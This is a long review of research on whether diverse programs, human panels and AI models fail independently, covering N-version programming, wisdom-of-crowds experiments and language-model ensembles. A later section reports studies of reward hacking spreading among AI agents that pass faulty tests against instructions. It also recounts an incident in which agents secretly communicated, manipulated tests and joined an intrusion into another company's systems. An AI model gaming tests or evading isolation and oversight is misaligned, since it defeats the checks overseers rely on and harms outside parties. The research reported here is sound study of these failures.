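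Each system ran its own selection of models, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the system from that of the model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* suggests that the model matters more than the language or the prompt. Groups of three programs from the same model achieved 27 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, while groups from different models achieved 44 per cent. Asking a model for unconventional solutions made little difference. Failures were also more strongly correlated on unusual inputs, such as the largest or smallest values allowed, than on ordinary ones, which is discouraging for the use of varied programs to protect against rare events.

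### Larger populations and deliberate differences

A few dozen programs are too few to show what usually happens across many kinds of task. The Online Judge, a website where people all over the world submit solutions to about 1,500 programming problems, has a much larger collection of 2.5 million programs. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) analysed solutions to more than 60 of these problems, using only each person's first attempt, and calculated how often both programs in a random pair would fail.

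He then removed the least reliable programs step by step to see how the benefit of a second program changed. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. Among reliable ones, a pair failed about 100 times less often than a single program on average. If a typical program fails once in 100,000 cases, a pair would fail about once in 10 million, compared with once in 10 billion if their failures were independent. A plausible reason is that the remaining programs have few careless errors, and the errors they do have are ones that many people make.

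On one simple programming problem, 8,069 incorrect first attempts fell into about 1,000 groups, each with its own set of failing cases. This variety supports the third premise of the argument for diversity, that different models fail on different cases. The support is limited, though, because only a few of the groups were common, which means people tend to fail in the same few ways.

Writing the two programs in different languages gave only a little extra benefit when the languages were C, C++ and Pascal. Pascal programmers made almost no mistakes in a kind of loop that C and C++ programmers often got wrong, but van der Meulen found no other striking difference between the languages. He also tested simple checks of whether an answer was plausible. These reduced failures less than a second program did, and whether a check matched the errors people had made was largely luck. Unlike a second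 program, the checks worked about as well for reliable programs as for unreliable ones.

These programs were short, and van der Meulen had no control over who wrote them or how. But his results cover many kinds of problem, so they are unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of one task, as Knight and Leveson's might.

Engineers can also require programs to differ. Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, tested such requirements on a large population of programs. Some combinations did much better than those in which programmers differed only by chance, but the benefit varied widely between requirements and between problems. They concluded that no simple rule such as "the more diversity the better" applies.

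Occasionally, two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs to protect a nuclear reactor. In a follow-up study, researchers switched individual faults from the early versions on and off. In some pairs, one program's fault could only produce a wrong "1" and the other's only a wrong "0", so the two programs were never wrong about the same case. A watcher who errs only by raising false alarms and one who errs only by missing threats would complement each other in the same way, though someone would still have to decide which to believe when they disagreed.

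### Threats without a specification

Across these experiments, reliable programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, whether people or AI agents wrote them. Groups of programs still failed less often than single ones. Both findings probably hold for people who watch for danger, since they also find the same cases hard and make some mistakes that others don't. The size of the benefit is much less likely to carry over. It was 3-fold for the AI agents, 19-fold for the students and anywhere from 2-fold to 64-fold in the NASA data, even though all used a majority vote of three.

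The specification can also be a common cause of failure. In a German experiment that Bishop reviews, it caused 12 of the 104 faults in three reactor programs. Acceptance testing removed most of the programmers' own errors, but 10 of the 12 specification faults were among the 18 that remained. An agency that trains its watchers on familiar diseases could have the same problem. Training would make their individual mistakes rarer, but they would still share whatever it left out.

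Bishop therefore recommends adding variety at a higher level when possible. For example, a nuclear plant can have two shutdown systems that work in different ways, such as control rods and water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. He warns that relying too much on varied software may only give "high conformity to the wrong specification".

These experiments count a program as failing when its answer differs from that of a reference program that follows the same specification. If an enemy missile met none of the specified launch conditions, all 27 of Knight and Leveson's programs would give no launch signal, and the experiment would record 27 correct answers. The measured correlations therefore leave out the failures that matter most for an unfamiliar threat, in which everyone has the same wrong idea of what to look for.

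People who face a new disease have no single specification to follow, however, which could make them more varied. In the project with teams from three countries, all the faults remaining in the final programs came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification. Five faults affected only one program and two affected two, because the teams had interpreted the gaps differently. But seven faults are too few to show how often this happens, and epidemiologists who learned from the same textbooks might fill the gaps in the same way. They would also have no reference program for checking which interpretation was right.

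## Experiments with groups of people

Separately written programs cannot influence each other, but the members of a panel usually hear one another's views before they decide. This may alert everyone to a problem that only one member had noticed, or lead everyone to make the same mistake. Researchers have tested the effect of contact by letting members of some groups see each other's estimates and keeping members of other groups apart.

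### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and estimated each quantity five times. After each estimate, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's estimates on another two, and nothing on the remaining two. They earned money for estimates close to the truth and nothing for agreeing with each other.

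When the students could see other estimates, their own grew much closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value also lay nearer the edge of the range of estimates. Compared with groups without contact, one had to include about one more estimate on each side of the middle one to enclose the true value. Yet the students became more confident. A health agency that consulted such a panel would find its advisers confident and in close agreement, and might easily take this as a sign that they were right.

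Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, got a more encouraging result from a larger experiment. They placed 1,040 people in online networks of 40. In half of the 26 networks, everyone was connected to four others. In the rest, one randomly chosen person was connected to everyone else, and the others only to that person. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats, then revised their estimates twice, each time after seeing the average estimate of the people they were connected to. Another 320 people revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

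In the networks with equal connections, the spread of estimates fell by 43 per cent, but the error of the group's average also fell, by about 10 per cent. That error fell in 12 of the 13 networks. The typical member's error fell by 23 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for people who had no contact.

The average improved because people with accurate first estimates tended to change them less. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people estimate 90 and 150, so their average is 120. If each moves halfway to the average, their new estimates are 105 and 135, and the average is still 120. If the more accurate person moves only 6 points and the other moves 24, their estimates become 96 and 126, and the average improves to 111. The average improved more in networks where this tendency was stronger.

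In the networks with one central person, the error of the average fell from 0.56 to 0.32 standard deviations when that person's estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it pulled the group away from it. Choosing a central person with a good record would hardly have helped, because people who were accurate on one question were barely more likely to be accurate on another (the correlations were about 0.03 and 0.04 for the two types of question).

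### Why the results differ

The two experiments' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Lorenz and colleagues did find that the group's error fell slightly, though their statistical tests only partly supported this. In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, a doctoral thesis that includes a version of the later experiment, Becker (2018) argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement that theory predicts.

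How researchers calculate the average also matters. The true population density of Switzerland was 184 people per square kilometre. The Zurich students' median first estimate was 130, but their mean was 2,644 because a few guessed enormous numbers. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which limits the effect of such guesses. But the median was below the true value on all six questions, so the students also shared a bias towards low estimates.

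*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including both of these. When first estimates had a long tail of very high values, groups did better if a few people had most of the influence. When the estimates were closer to a bell curve, groups did better if influence was more equal. A few extremely high guesses can pull an ordinary average far from the truth, but a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one of them. In Zurich, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate only 21 per cent of the time.

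This is as much a reason to avoid the ordinary average as to have leaders. An agency that expects a few wild estimates could use the median instead, but the median would also discard a correct warning from a single member.

### Better individuals in a worse group

Whether contact helps also depends on whether one measures the accuracy of the group's average or of its individual members. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the spread of estimates falls and the error of the group's average stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average. Becker cites a 2011 reanalysis that found this in the Zurich data.

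Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, examined 2,236 trials from six earlier studies, with one group answering one question in each trial. The spread of estimates fell in 90 per cent of trials. When people had equal connections or talked freely, those who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in trials where the group's average got worse. The most accurate quarter of participants usually improved too, although the data could not show whether this holds for real experts. In networks with one central person, however, people who revised were about as likely to get worse as to improve when the group's average got worse.

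Their theory explains how a group's average estimate can become less accurate while its members' individual estimates improve. The average moves towards the truth if accurate people have more influence than others, and away from it if people whose estimates are merely close to the average have too much influence. Even following the most accurate member can make the average worse. If three people estimate 80, 90 and 130 and the true value is 100, their average is exactly right, but if they all adopt the best individual estimate, 90, their average will be 10 too low.

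Pilgrim and Becker conclude that contact needs careful management when a group makes one decision, but that it reliably helps people who will make separate decisions. The second conclusion is less reassuring for a group meant as a hedge. Suppose an outbreak will fill 170 beds, and three hospitals prepare for 60, 90 and 180 patients. If they talk and settle on the average, 110, their average error falls from about 67 beds to 60. But the one hospital that had prepared enough beds no longer has enough. If that hospital could have taken patients from the others, the region would have been safer with the original, less accurate estimates.

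### Reasons, pressure and dissent

Unlike the participants in Zurich, who saw only numbers, those in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) could explain their answers to each other. Students answered 16 questions alone, then discussed each one for 90 seconds in an online chat group of 8 to 10 people and answered again. Their estimates improved significantly on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who answered twice without discussion did not improve significantly on any. When students estimated the height of the world's tallest building, which was 2,723 feet, the median error fell from 2,093 feet to 948 in one set of discussion groups, but only from 1,770 to 1,673 among those who worked alone.

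The chat page also showed everyone's first estimates, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reasons from that of the numbers. An earlier study that Gürçay and colleagues cite found that groups that received both were more accurate than groups that received only numbers. Reasons should matter even more to an outbreak panel. A wastewater analyst who reports only a 60 per cent chance of an outbreak gives her colleagues little to check, but if she explains which pathogen she found and where, they can look for it themselves.

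All these participants were anonymous or nearly so and had no reason to please each other, unlike the members of most committees. Becker recounts Solomon Asch's 1951 finding that people would give an obviously false answer after learning that everyone else disagreed with them. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated the experiment with some participants who could see each other and others who were anonymous. Both groups conformed, but the anonymous participants conformed significantly less. People therefore seem to go along with a majority partly because they think it may be right and partly to avoid standing out. The group will not hear a warning from someone who conforms only to avoid standing out, even if she still believes it.

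The *Delphi method* is designed to let people share information without the social pressure of a discussion. A moderator collects estimates and reasons, circulates them without names and lets people revise their answers over several rounds. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1999 review in which Delphi groups outperformed sets of people working independently in 23 studies and tied with them in two. Delphi groups also outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies and tied with them in two.

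Some organisations instead appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the group. None of these experiments assigned anyone that role, but Becker and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that it can replace sincere dissent. Their groups improved because the people who held to their estimates tended to be the accurate ones. A devil's advocate holds to a position because it was assigned to her, so her persistence is no evidence that she is right. She could still be useful if her arguments led the group to check something it had overlooked.

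### Solving problems alone or in sequence

In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) tested whether people should build on each other's solutions or search separately. They gave 48 people puzzles with ten light bulbs that could each be on or off. Every combination had a score, and participants changed one bulb at a time to look for a higher score. Each person could change only three of the bulbs in some puzzles and six in others. In groups of eight, either each person started from the previous person's final solution, or all eight worked alone and the group took the best result.

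On simple puzzles, where small improvements led towards the best solution, the chains did better than the people working alone because one person could adjust bulbs that the previous person could not reach. On complex puzzles, where small improvements often led to a dead end, the people working alone did better because they reached different solutions, at least one of which was likely to be good. Chains also had no memory of earlier solutions. About 11 per cent of the time, people who tried a worse solution did not immediately go back, so someone late in a chain could lose the best solution the group had found. Adding people to a chain therefore sometimes made the result worse.

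This experiment also directly tests diversity in what people can try. Yahosseini and Moussaïd measured a group's diversity by how many bulbs only one member of a typical pair could change. More diverse groups found better solutions, whichever way they worked. Diversity accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in results among groups of people working alone, but only about 1 per cent among chains. Everyone in the same condition could change the same number of bulbs, so the more diverse groups did not simply have more capable members.

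The result supports the finding from Hong and Page's ring model that a team benefits when its members can make different moves. But the experimenters imposed the differences, so the result does not show that people who differ in training, nationality or sex would search differently. The puzzle also displayed the score after every change, so nobody had to persuade a teammate that a solution was better.

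### When nobody can check the answer

Groups do much worse when good solutions are hard to recognise. *The more the merrier* (Amir, Amir and colleagues, 2018) compared two kinds of puzzle in an online experiment with 296 people. In one, participants had to find a closed loop that visited every point on a map exactly once. In the other, they had to find a first move that guaranteed a win in a two-player game. The players took turns moving along the links between points without returning to any point, and the first player who could not move lost.

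Just under a fifth of participants solved each of the hard versions. Anyone can check a loop by tracing it, but checking a first move means working through all the ways the game could continue. The researchers showed each participant a correct solution and a wrong one and asked whether to accept each. Among those who had failed to solve the loop puzzle, 88 per cent accepted the correct solution and 6 per cent accepted the wrong one. For the game, 36 per cent accepted the correct solution and 55 per cent accepted the wrong one.

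Amir and colleagues used these answers to calculate how often a majority would accept the right solution and reject the wrong one. They did not observe real groups of different sizes. Larger groups always did better on the loop puzzle, but performance on the game peaked at 12 members and then declined.

A group of 12 already has a roughly 90 per cent chance of including someone who has solved the game, so extra members add few new solutions. They also add votes, but slightly less than half of all participants would vote for the correct solution. Under simplified assumptions, when 18 per cent of members can solve a problem, larger groups keep improving only if more than 39 per cent of the others can judge a solution correctly. A small improvement in people's ability to check answers could therefore matter more than adding many people.

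Accepting a solution is similar to raising an alarm, because a reviewer can miss a correct solution or accept a wrong one. The table shows what would happen if two people who had failed to solve a puzzle reviewed a solution independently and acceptance by either was enough.

| Puzzle | Correct solution accepted by one reviewer | By either of two | Wrong solution accepted by one reviewer | By either of two |
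|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 88% | 99% | 6% | 12% |
| Game | 36% | 59% | 55% | 80% |

For the loop puzzle, adding a second reviewer catches nearly all the correct solutions that the first one misses, but doubles the number of false acceptances. Two doctors who read the same scan face the same trade-off if either can call the patient back. The trade-off may be well worthwhile, and pooling radiologists' readings can even reduce both kinds of error, but only if readers are more likely to flag a diseased scan than a healthy one. In the game, reviewers were more likely to accept the wrong solution than the correct one, so requiring more or fewer votes would not make them useful.

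Amir and colleagues suggest letting a large group propose solutions and a separate group of experts choose among them. This should work when the experts can recognise a good answer they did not come up with. For an unfamiliar disease, the agency may not know who those experts are, and it might do better to work on a test that makes the answer easier to check.

### Questions with known answers

To measure accuracy, the experimenters had to choose questions they could already answer. Lorenz and colleagues also avoided questions about which the students would have no idea, and Gürçay and colleagues chose 16 questions from a pilot set of 54 because they were neither too hard nor too easy. These choices were sensible, but they excluded cases in which everyone's model leaves out something essential. The participants also knew what to estimate, whereas a panel can't estimate how far an unfamiliar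 disease has spread until someone suspects that it exists.

The tasks were also short. Becker and colleagues allowed one minute for each answer, and most participants were strangers. Over several months, members of a real panel could learn whose warnings to trust, which would make communication among them more useful. They could also grow more alike, or learn to ignore a colleague who had raised too many false alarms.

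Finally, the estimation experiments rewarded people for accuracy and generally treated errors of the same size alike, whether the estimate was too low or too high. Nobody had to decide whether to act on one person's estimate, for example by closing a port. A group that learned to estimate accurately under these conditions might still dismiss an outlier who was right about a rare disaster, because dismissing outliers would usually improve its score.

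## Experiments with AI models as the diverse agents

Researchers can give the same 10,000 questions to hundreds of language models, a scale no experiment with people could match. They can rerun a model with different instructions or evidence, and control exactly which parts of other models' work it receives. This lets them separate kinds of diversity that usually occur together in a human panel.

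Language models are also a hard test of the argument for diversity, because there are good reasons to expect them to fail in the same cases. Developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods, and many are modified versions of the same earlier model. Epidemiologists who learned from the same textbooks have this problem to a lesser degree.

### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards, HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions). The models' wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time on HELM and 42 per cent on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 33 and 13 per cent if they had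 chosen randomly among the wrong options.

Users can tell that something is wrong when two models make different errors, because the models' answers disagree, but not when both models make the same error.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Even two strangers who both got a question wrong would choose the same wrong option more often than chance. But agreement also depends on the models' origins. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and two with the same basic architecture matched about 8 points more often.

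More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they had different developers and architectures. On HELM, agreement was about 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher, and 2 points higher when both models had the same developer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. If c is how often two models agree and e is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, their similarity is

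κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

If two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right and their answers are independent, both will be right on 64 per cent of questions and both will choose the same wrong option on about 1.3 per cent, so the expected agreement, e, is 0.653. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, κ is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in the same band, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

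The trend might arise because strong models mostly miss hard questions, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since accurate models that agree on the true answer would all be marked wrong. In their study of numerical estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 per cent of the official answers as possibly wrong, but removing them barely changed the models' shared errors.

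Shared mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 per cent to the smaller Qwen model's 41. All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy.

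Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which firms use language models to screen applicants, and each firm interviews the top quarter. This resembles a single-alarm rule, because an applicant gets an interview if any one firm's model rates her highly. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the gap is error, but the 20 models clearly gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

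### Questions that every model gets wrong

The most important figure for a group meant as a hedge is how often all its members fail at once, because a method that picks one of their answers, such as a vote, can't be right when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026) measured this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* for up to 67 models from 21 developers, including some of the strongest available in mid-2026. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar figures for 15 models.

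| Test | Models | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% |
| Colombian law, multiple choice | 15 | 90.5% | 98.4% |

All 67 models failed on the same 5.2 per cent of the mathematics problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1 per cent. The prediction was accurate for groups of two and became less accurate as groups grew, as one would expect if a few problems were too hard for every model. But 5.2 per cent is only 17 problems. A faulty answer key, or a grading program that rejected correct answers in an unusual format, would also make all 67 models appear to fail, so a few such cases could account for much of the gap.

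The science result is less reassuring because a model can pick the correct answer to a multiple-choice question by luck. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on 10 of them, whereas at least one model had answered each of the 79 correctly with the options. A panel of AI judges graded the free answers and may have made mistakes, but the change is large. Someone watching for an unfamiliar disease has no list of options either, so multiple-choice tests probably underestimate the models' shared blind spot in this kind of work.

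The last two columns of the table differ by 8 to 15 percentage points, which is the most a group could gain by always choosing the right member's answer. In practice, groups gain little of this. On the law questions, a majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, 6 points less than the best model alone. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Chen found that, across 455 groups of three models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier set.

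Voting does badly in these tests partly because two weak models can outvote a strong one. Voting may also add little when the models are about equally good. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models judged whether predicted events had happened, and each was right about 82 per cent of the time. Their majority vote was right 82.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 91 per cent if their errors had been independent. The models often failed together because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous or misleading.

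Chen also tried to predict which model would be right about each question. At least one model in the group was often right, but Chen could not reliably tell which one from the question. A simple program captured about 9 per cent of the possible gain, and that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. More elaborate programs did worse than using the best single model for every question. When Chen gave a language model a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose, it picked the same model for every question.

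### Predicting which models will fail together

Anyone assembling a group of models before a new threat appears would want to know which ones are likely to fail independently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether the models' ordinary writing can predict this. They collected 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, then used a file-compression program to measure how much the replies differed between models.

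If two texts share patterns, a program can compress them together into less space than it would need for each one separately. Let C(x) be the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) the compressed size of x and y joined together. The distance between them is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

For example, if two replies compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes and the joined text compresses to 1,800, their distance is 800/1,200, or 0.67. If the joined text compresses to 1,300, the distance is 0.25. Tieman and Markou then shuffled each reply and repeated the calculation to remove differences that came only from how often each character appeared. The remaining distance measured differences in how the models put text together.

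They compared this measure with the models' shared wrong answers on ten sets of questions. To correct for tempting wrong options, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often a pair would match by chance. On all ten sets, pairs of models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers. The average rank correlation was −0.22, after controlling for accuracy and for differences in the meaning of the replies. Squaring the correlation suggests that the measure accounts for only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in how pairs ranked on shared wrong answers.

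Excess shared failure was still 48 per cent lower among the most different pairs than among the least different ones, though even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. However, the pairs that differed most in meaning failed together about as often as those that differed least, so choosing models because they express different ideas may provide little protection. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether a group selected with their measure makes fewer errors.

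### Different roles, evidence and models

Singer and Garzino Demo distinguish three ways to make AI agents differ: randomness in a model's output, instructions that give copies of one model different perspectives, and differences in the underlying models. A fourth way is to give agents different evidence.

Randomness is the easiest way to get varied answers, but repeating a question does not remove errors that come from the model itself. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that using different models only partly solved this problem, because the models' typical errors had a correlation of about 0.65 across questions.

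Using instructions to make agents diverse has had mixed results. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested copies of one model on competition mathematics and instructed them to use different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. The instructions did not help, and the accuracy of the underlying model mattered far more.

*When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) studied whether groups of five copies of a model could recover from a false starting point. The copies discussed a false claim, such as that eating only lemons cures cancer, and after four turns received an authoritative correction. Groups of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, accepted the correction in 44 per cent of 310 discussions. When each copy had a fixed role, such as sceptic or historian, the figure fell to 36 per cent. It rose to 62 per cent when copies without fixed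 roles were told to find a flaw in the consensus whenever their replies became too similar. Giving the same instruction at random times worked about as well. The idea of transient diversity would predict these results.

The instruction did not help groups of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted the correction in 26 per cent of discussions with the instruction and 27 per cent without it. It did make their replies more varied, so a user who measured only differences in wording would have thought it worked. Among the replies that Arman classified after an instruction to dissent, 94 per cent of Gemini's kept the false claim and defended it in a new way, compared with 24 per cent of GPT-4o mini's. In the lemon example, such a reply might stop crediting vitamin C and credit another compound in the fruit instead.

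GPT-4o mini was also the judge in this experiment, and judges tend to favour models like themselves, so the difference between the two models may be exaggerated. That bias is less likely to explain why the same instruction helped one model and not the other, since Arman compared each model's results with and without the instruction.

Giving agents different evidence produced a smaller gain. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.4 mini 375 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, with up to 30 documents for each question. They gave every copy the most relevant half of the documents and divided the rest among the three. Each copy made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. The final forecast combined the copies' probabilities, with more weight on those far from 50 per cent.

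The table shows what happened when Li and colleagues changed one feature at a time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25.

| Version | Brier score | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Every copy sees all the documents | 0.193 | 75.7% |
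| Equal weights in the final forecast | 0.196 | 74.9% |
| One round, with no discussion | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Copies exchange forecasts but no reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |

Dividing the evidence improved the score, but added only about eight correct forecasts out of 375. Sharing reasons made more than twice as much difference to the score, although Li and colleagues call dividing the evidence the key to effective discussion. Without the reasons, a copy could not learn what was in documents that only the others had seen. A third round of discussion made the forecasts worse, perhaps because the copies moved towards consensus after they had already exchanged most of their evidence.

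Giving extreme forecasts more weight worked well on these questions, but it would not stop the other models from outweighing a single model's warning. If nine models put the chance of an outbreak at 1 per cent and a tenth puts it at 90 per cent, this formula gives a combined probability of about 1.4 per cent, lower than the ordinary average of 9.9 per cent, because the nine low forecasts are also extreme and get heavy weight too.

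Using different underlying models can help if they are about equally accurate. Chen compared groups of similarly accurate models with groups of repeated answers from the best model. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between repeated answers. With three answers each, the mixed groups were right about 2.7 percentage points more often on average. On competition mathematics, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

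These experiments used different tasks, so they don't establish which source of diversity is best. The largest gain came from an instruction to dissent, but that gain disappeared when Arman changed the model. Dividing the evidence and mixing the models had smaller effects. Of the two, dividing the evidence has better support across models, since Li and colleagues' system also did better with discussion than without it on two other models.

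### When models learn from one another

AI models increasingly train on text written by earlier models. A model that trains repeatedly on its own output can lose information and reinforce its mistakes, which is called *model collapse*. If this happened across society, ideas could narrow to a small and possibly inaccurate set, which researchers call *knowledge collapse*. A varied population of models might slow this narrowing, since one model could supply information that another had lost.

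Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models that began as identical copies. The researchers divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text equally among the models in a group and trained each one on its share. The models then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them for the next round of training. After each round, the researchers measured how well the models predicted real text.

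A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, groups of four had the best average performance. Groups of 16 started badly, since each model had only a sixteenth of the text, but they improved over time. The best number of models rose with the number of rounds and the size of the models. Replacing 10 per cent of the generated text with real text in each round narrowed the differences between groups but changed the best number little.

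In this experiment, models in larger groups also trained on less text, which may itself be an advantage when the text is bad. Hodel and West ran further tests and concluded that the amount of data could not fully explain the result. Their models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 355 million adjustable parameters, so the best group size could be quite different for the models people use.

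The experiment shows that the most accurate arrangement today may not remain so. A health agency that relied on one excellent model might see no disadvantage in its early results, even if learning from that model's reports would make future models worse.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that make independent errors when tested separately may lose that independence once they can see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which their instructions forbade.

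Among agents that used one OpenAI model, 7 per cent cheated when they worked alone, and 94 per cent cheated when a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. If two agents each cheat 7 per cent of the time independently, both cheat about 0.5 per cent of the time. If the second agent sees that the first one's cheat was accepted, both cheat about 6.6 per cent of the time (0.07 × 0.94), 13 times as often. Testing each agent in isolation would not reveal this increase.

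In teams that started with an empty record, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any contact with each other. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone also cheated often when they read that sentence. A shared instruction can therefore make agents fail together even without contact.

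Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that saw them in the record cheated. The agents may have taken the record as permission to cheat, or they may have learned from it a method that worked. Vaid found evidence for both. Agents copied a cheat more often if it was labelled as accepted, but most copied one even when it was labelled as rejected.

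In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 per cent. Warnings worked less well once a cheat had been accepted, and 82 per cent of agents that read one then still cheated. On a second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the behaviour did not always carry over to new work.

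One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Including a model like this might protect a mixed team, since warnings from honest agents can help. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models, so which model resists may depend on the setting.

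All of these tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a related incident outside such experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised efforts to manipulate the tests. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems.

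Törnberg recommends recording each agent's judgement before it sees the others', and choosing reviewers from different operators and model families. The first measure protects only the initial judgement, and only if the agents have no other way to communicate, which an agency relying on it would have to check.

### Many models or one

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that deep intellectual breakthroughs in AI will come from varied teams of agents, and that the field focuses too much on building a single best model. They give the example of peptic ulcers, which most researchers attributed to stomach acid for decades, partly because an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters continued to pursue the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be correct. A team can also assign caution to some members and boldness to others, traits that are difficult for one researcher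 or model to combine.

Singer and Garzino Demo reject some easy ways to get these benefits. A model that criticises its own work will probably miss whatever its training left out, and playing devil's advocate does not give it new knowledge. Arman's results with Gemini support this. Singer and Garzino Demo therefore favour models with different training data or architectures, whose errors they expect to be much less correlated.

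The measurements only partly support that expectation. Differences between models reduce shared errors, but more accurate models have more errors in common, even when they come from different makers. Goel and colleagues found early signs that an alternative architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse. The best single model also usually beats a vote among models. Singer and Garzino Demo cite Hong and Page's work as proof that varied groups can be expected to outperform experts, but the ring simulation doesn't support a claim that strong.

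However, voting is a poor test of their proposal, which is for agents to build on each other's ideas, as the agents on Hong and Page's ring do. A team that combined two partial solutions could solve a problem that every member had failed alone. Discovery also needs only one success, provided that someone can recognise it. At least one model was right on 95 per cent of the mathematics problems and 92 per cent of the programming problems, about 10 percentage points more than the best single model. If a proof checker or reliable tests can identify the correct answer, a varied team could achieve most of that gain.

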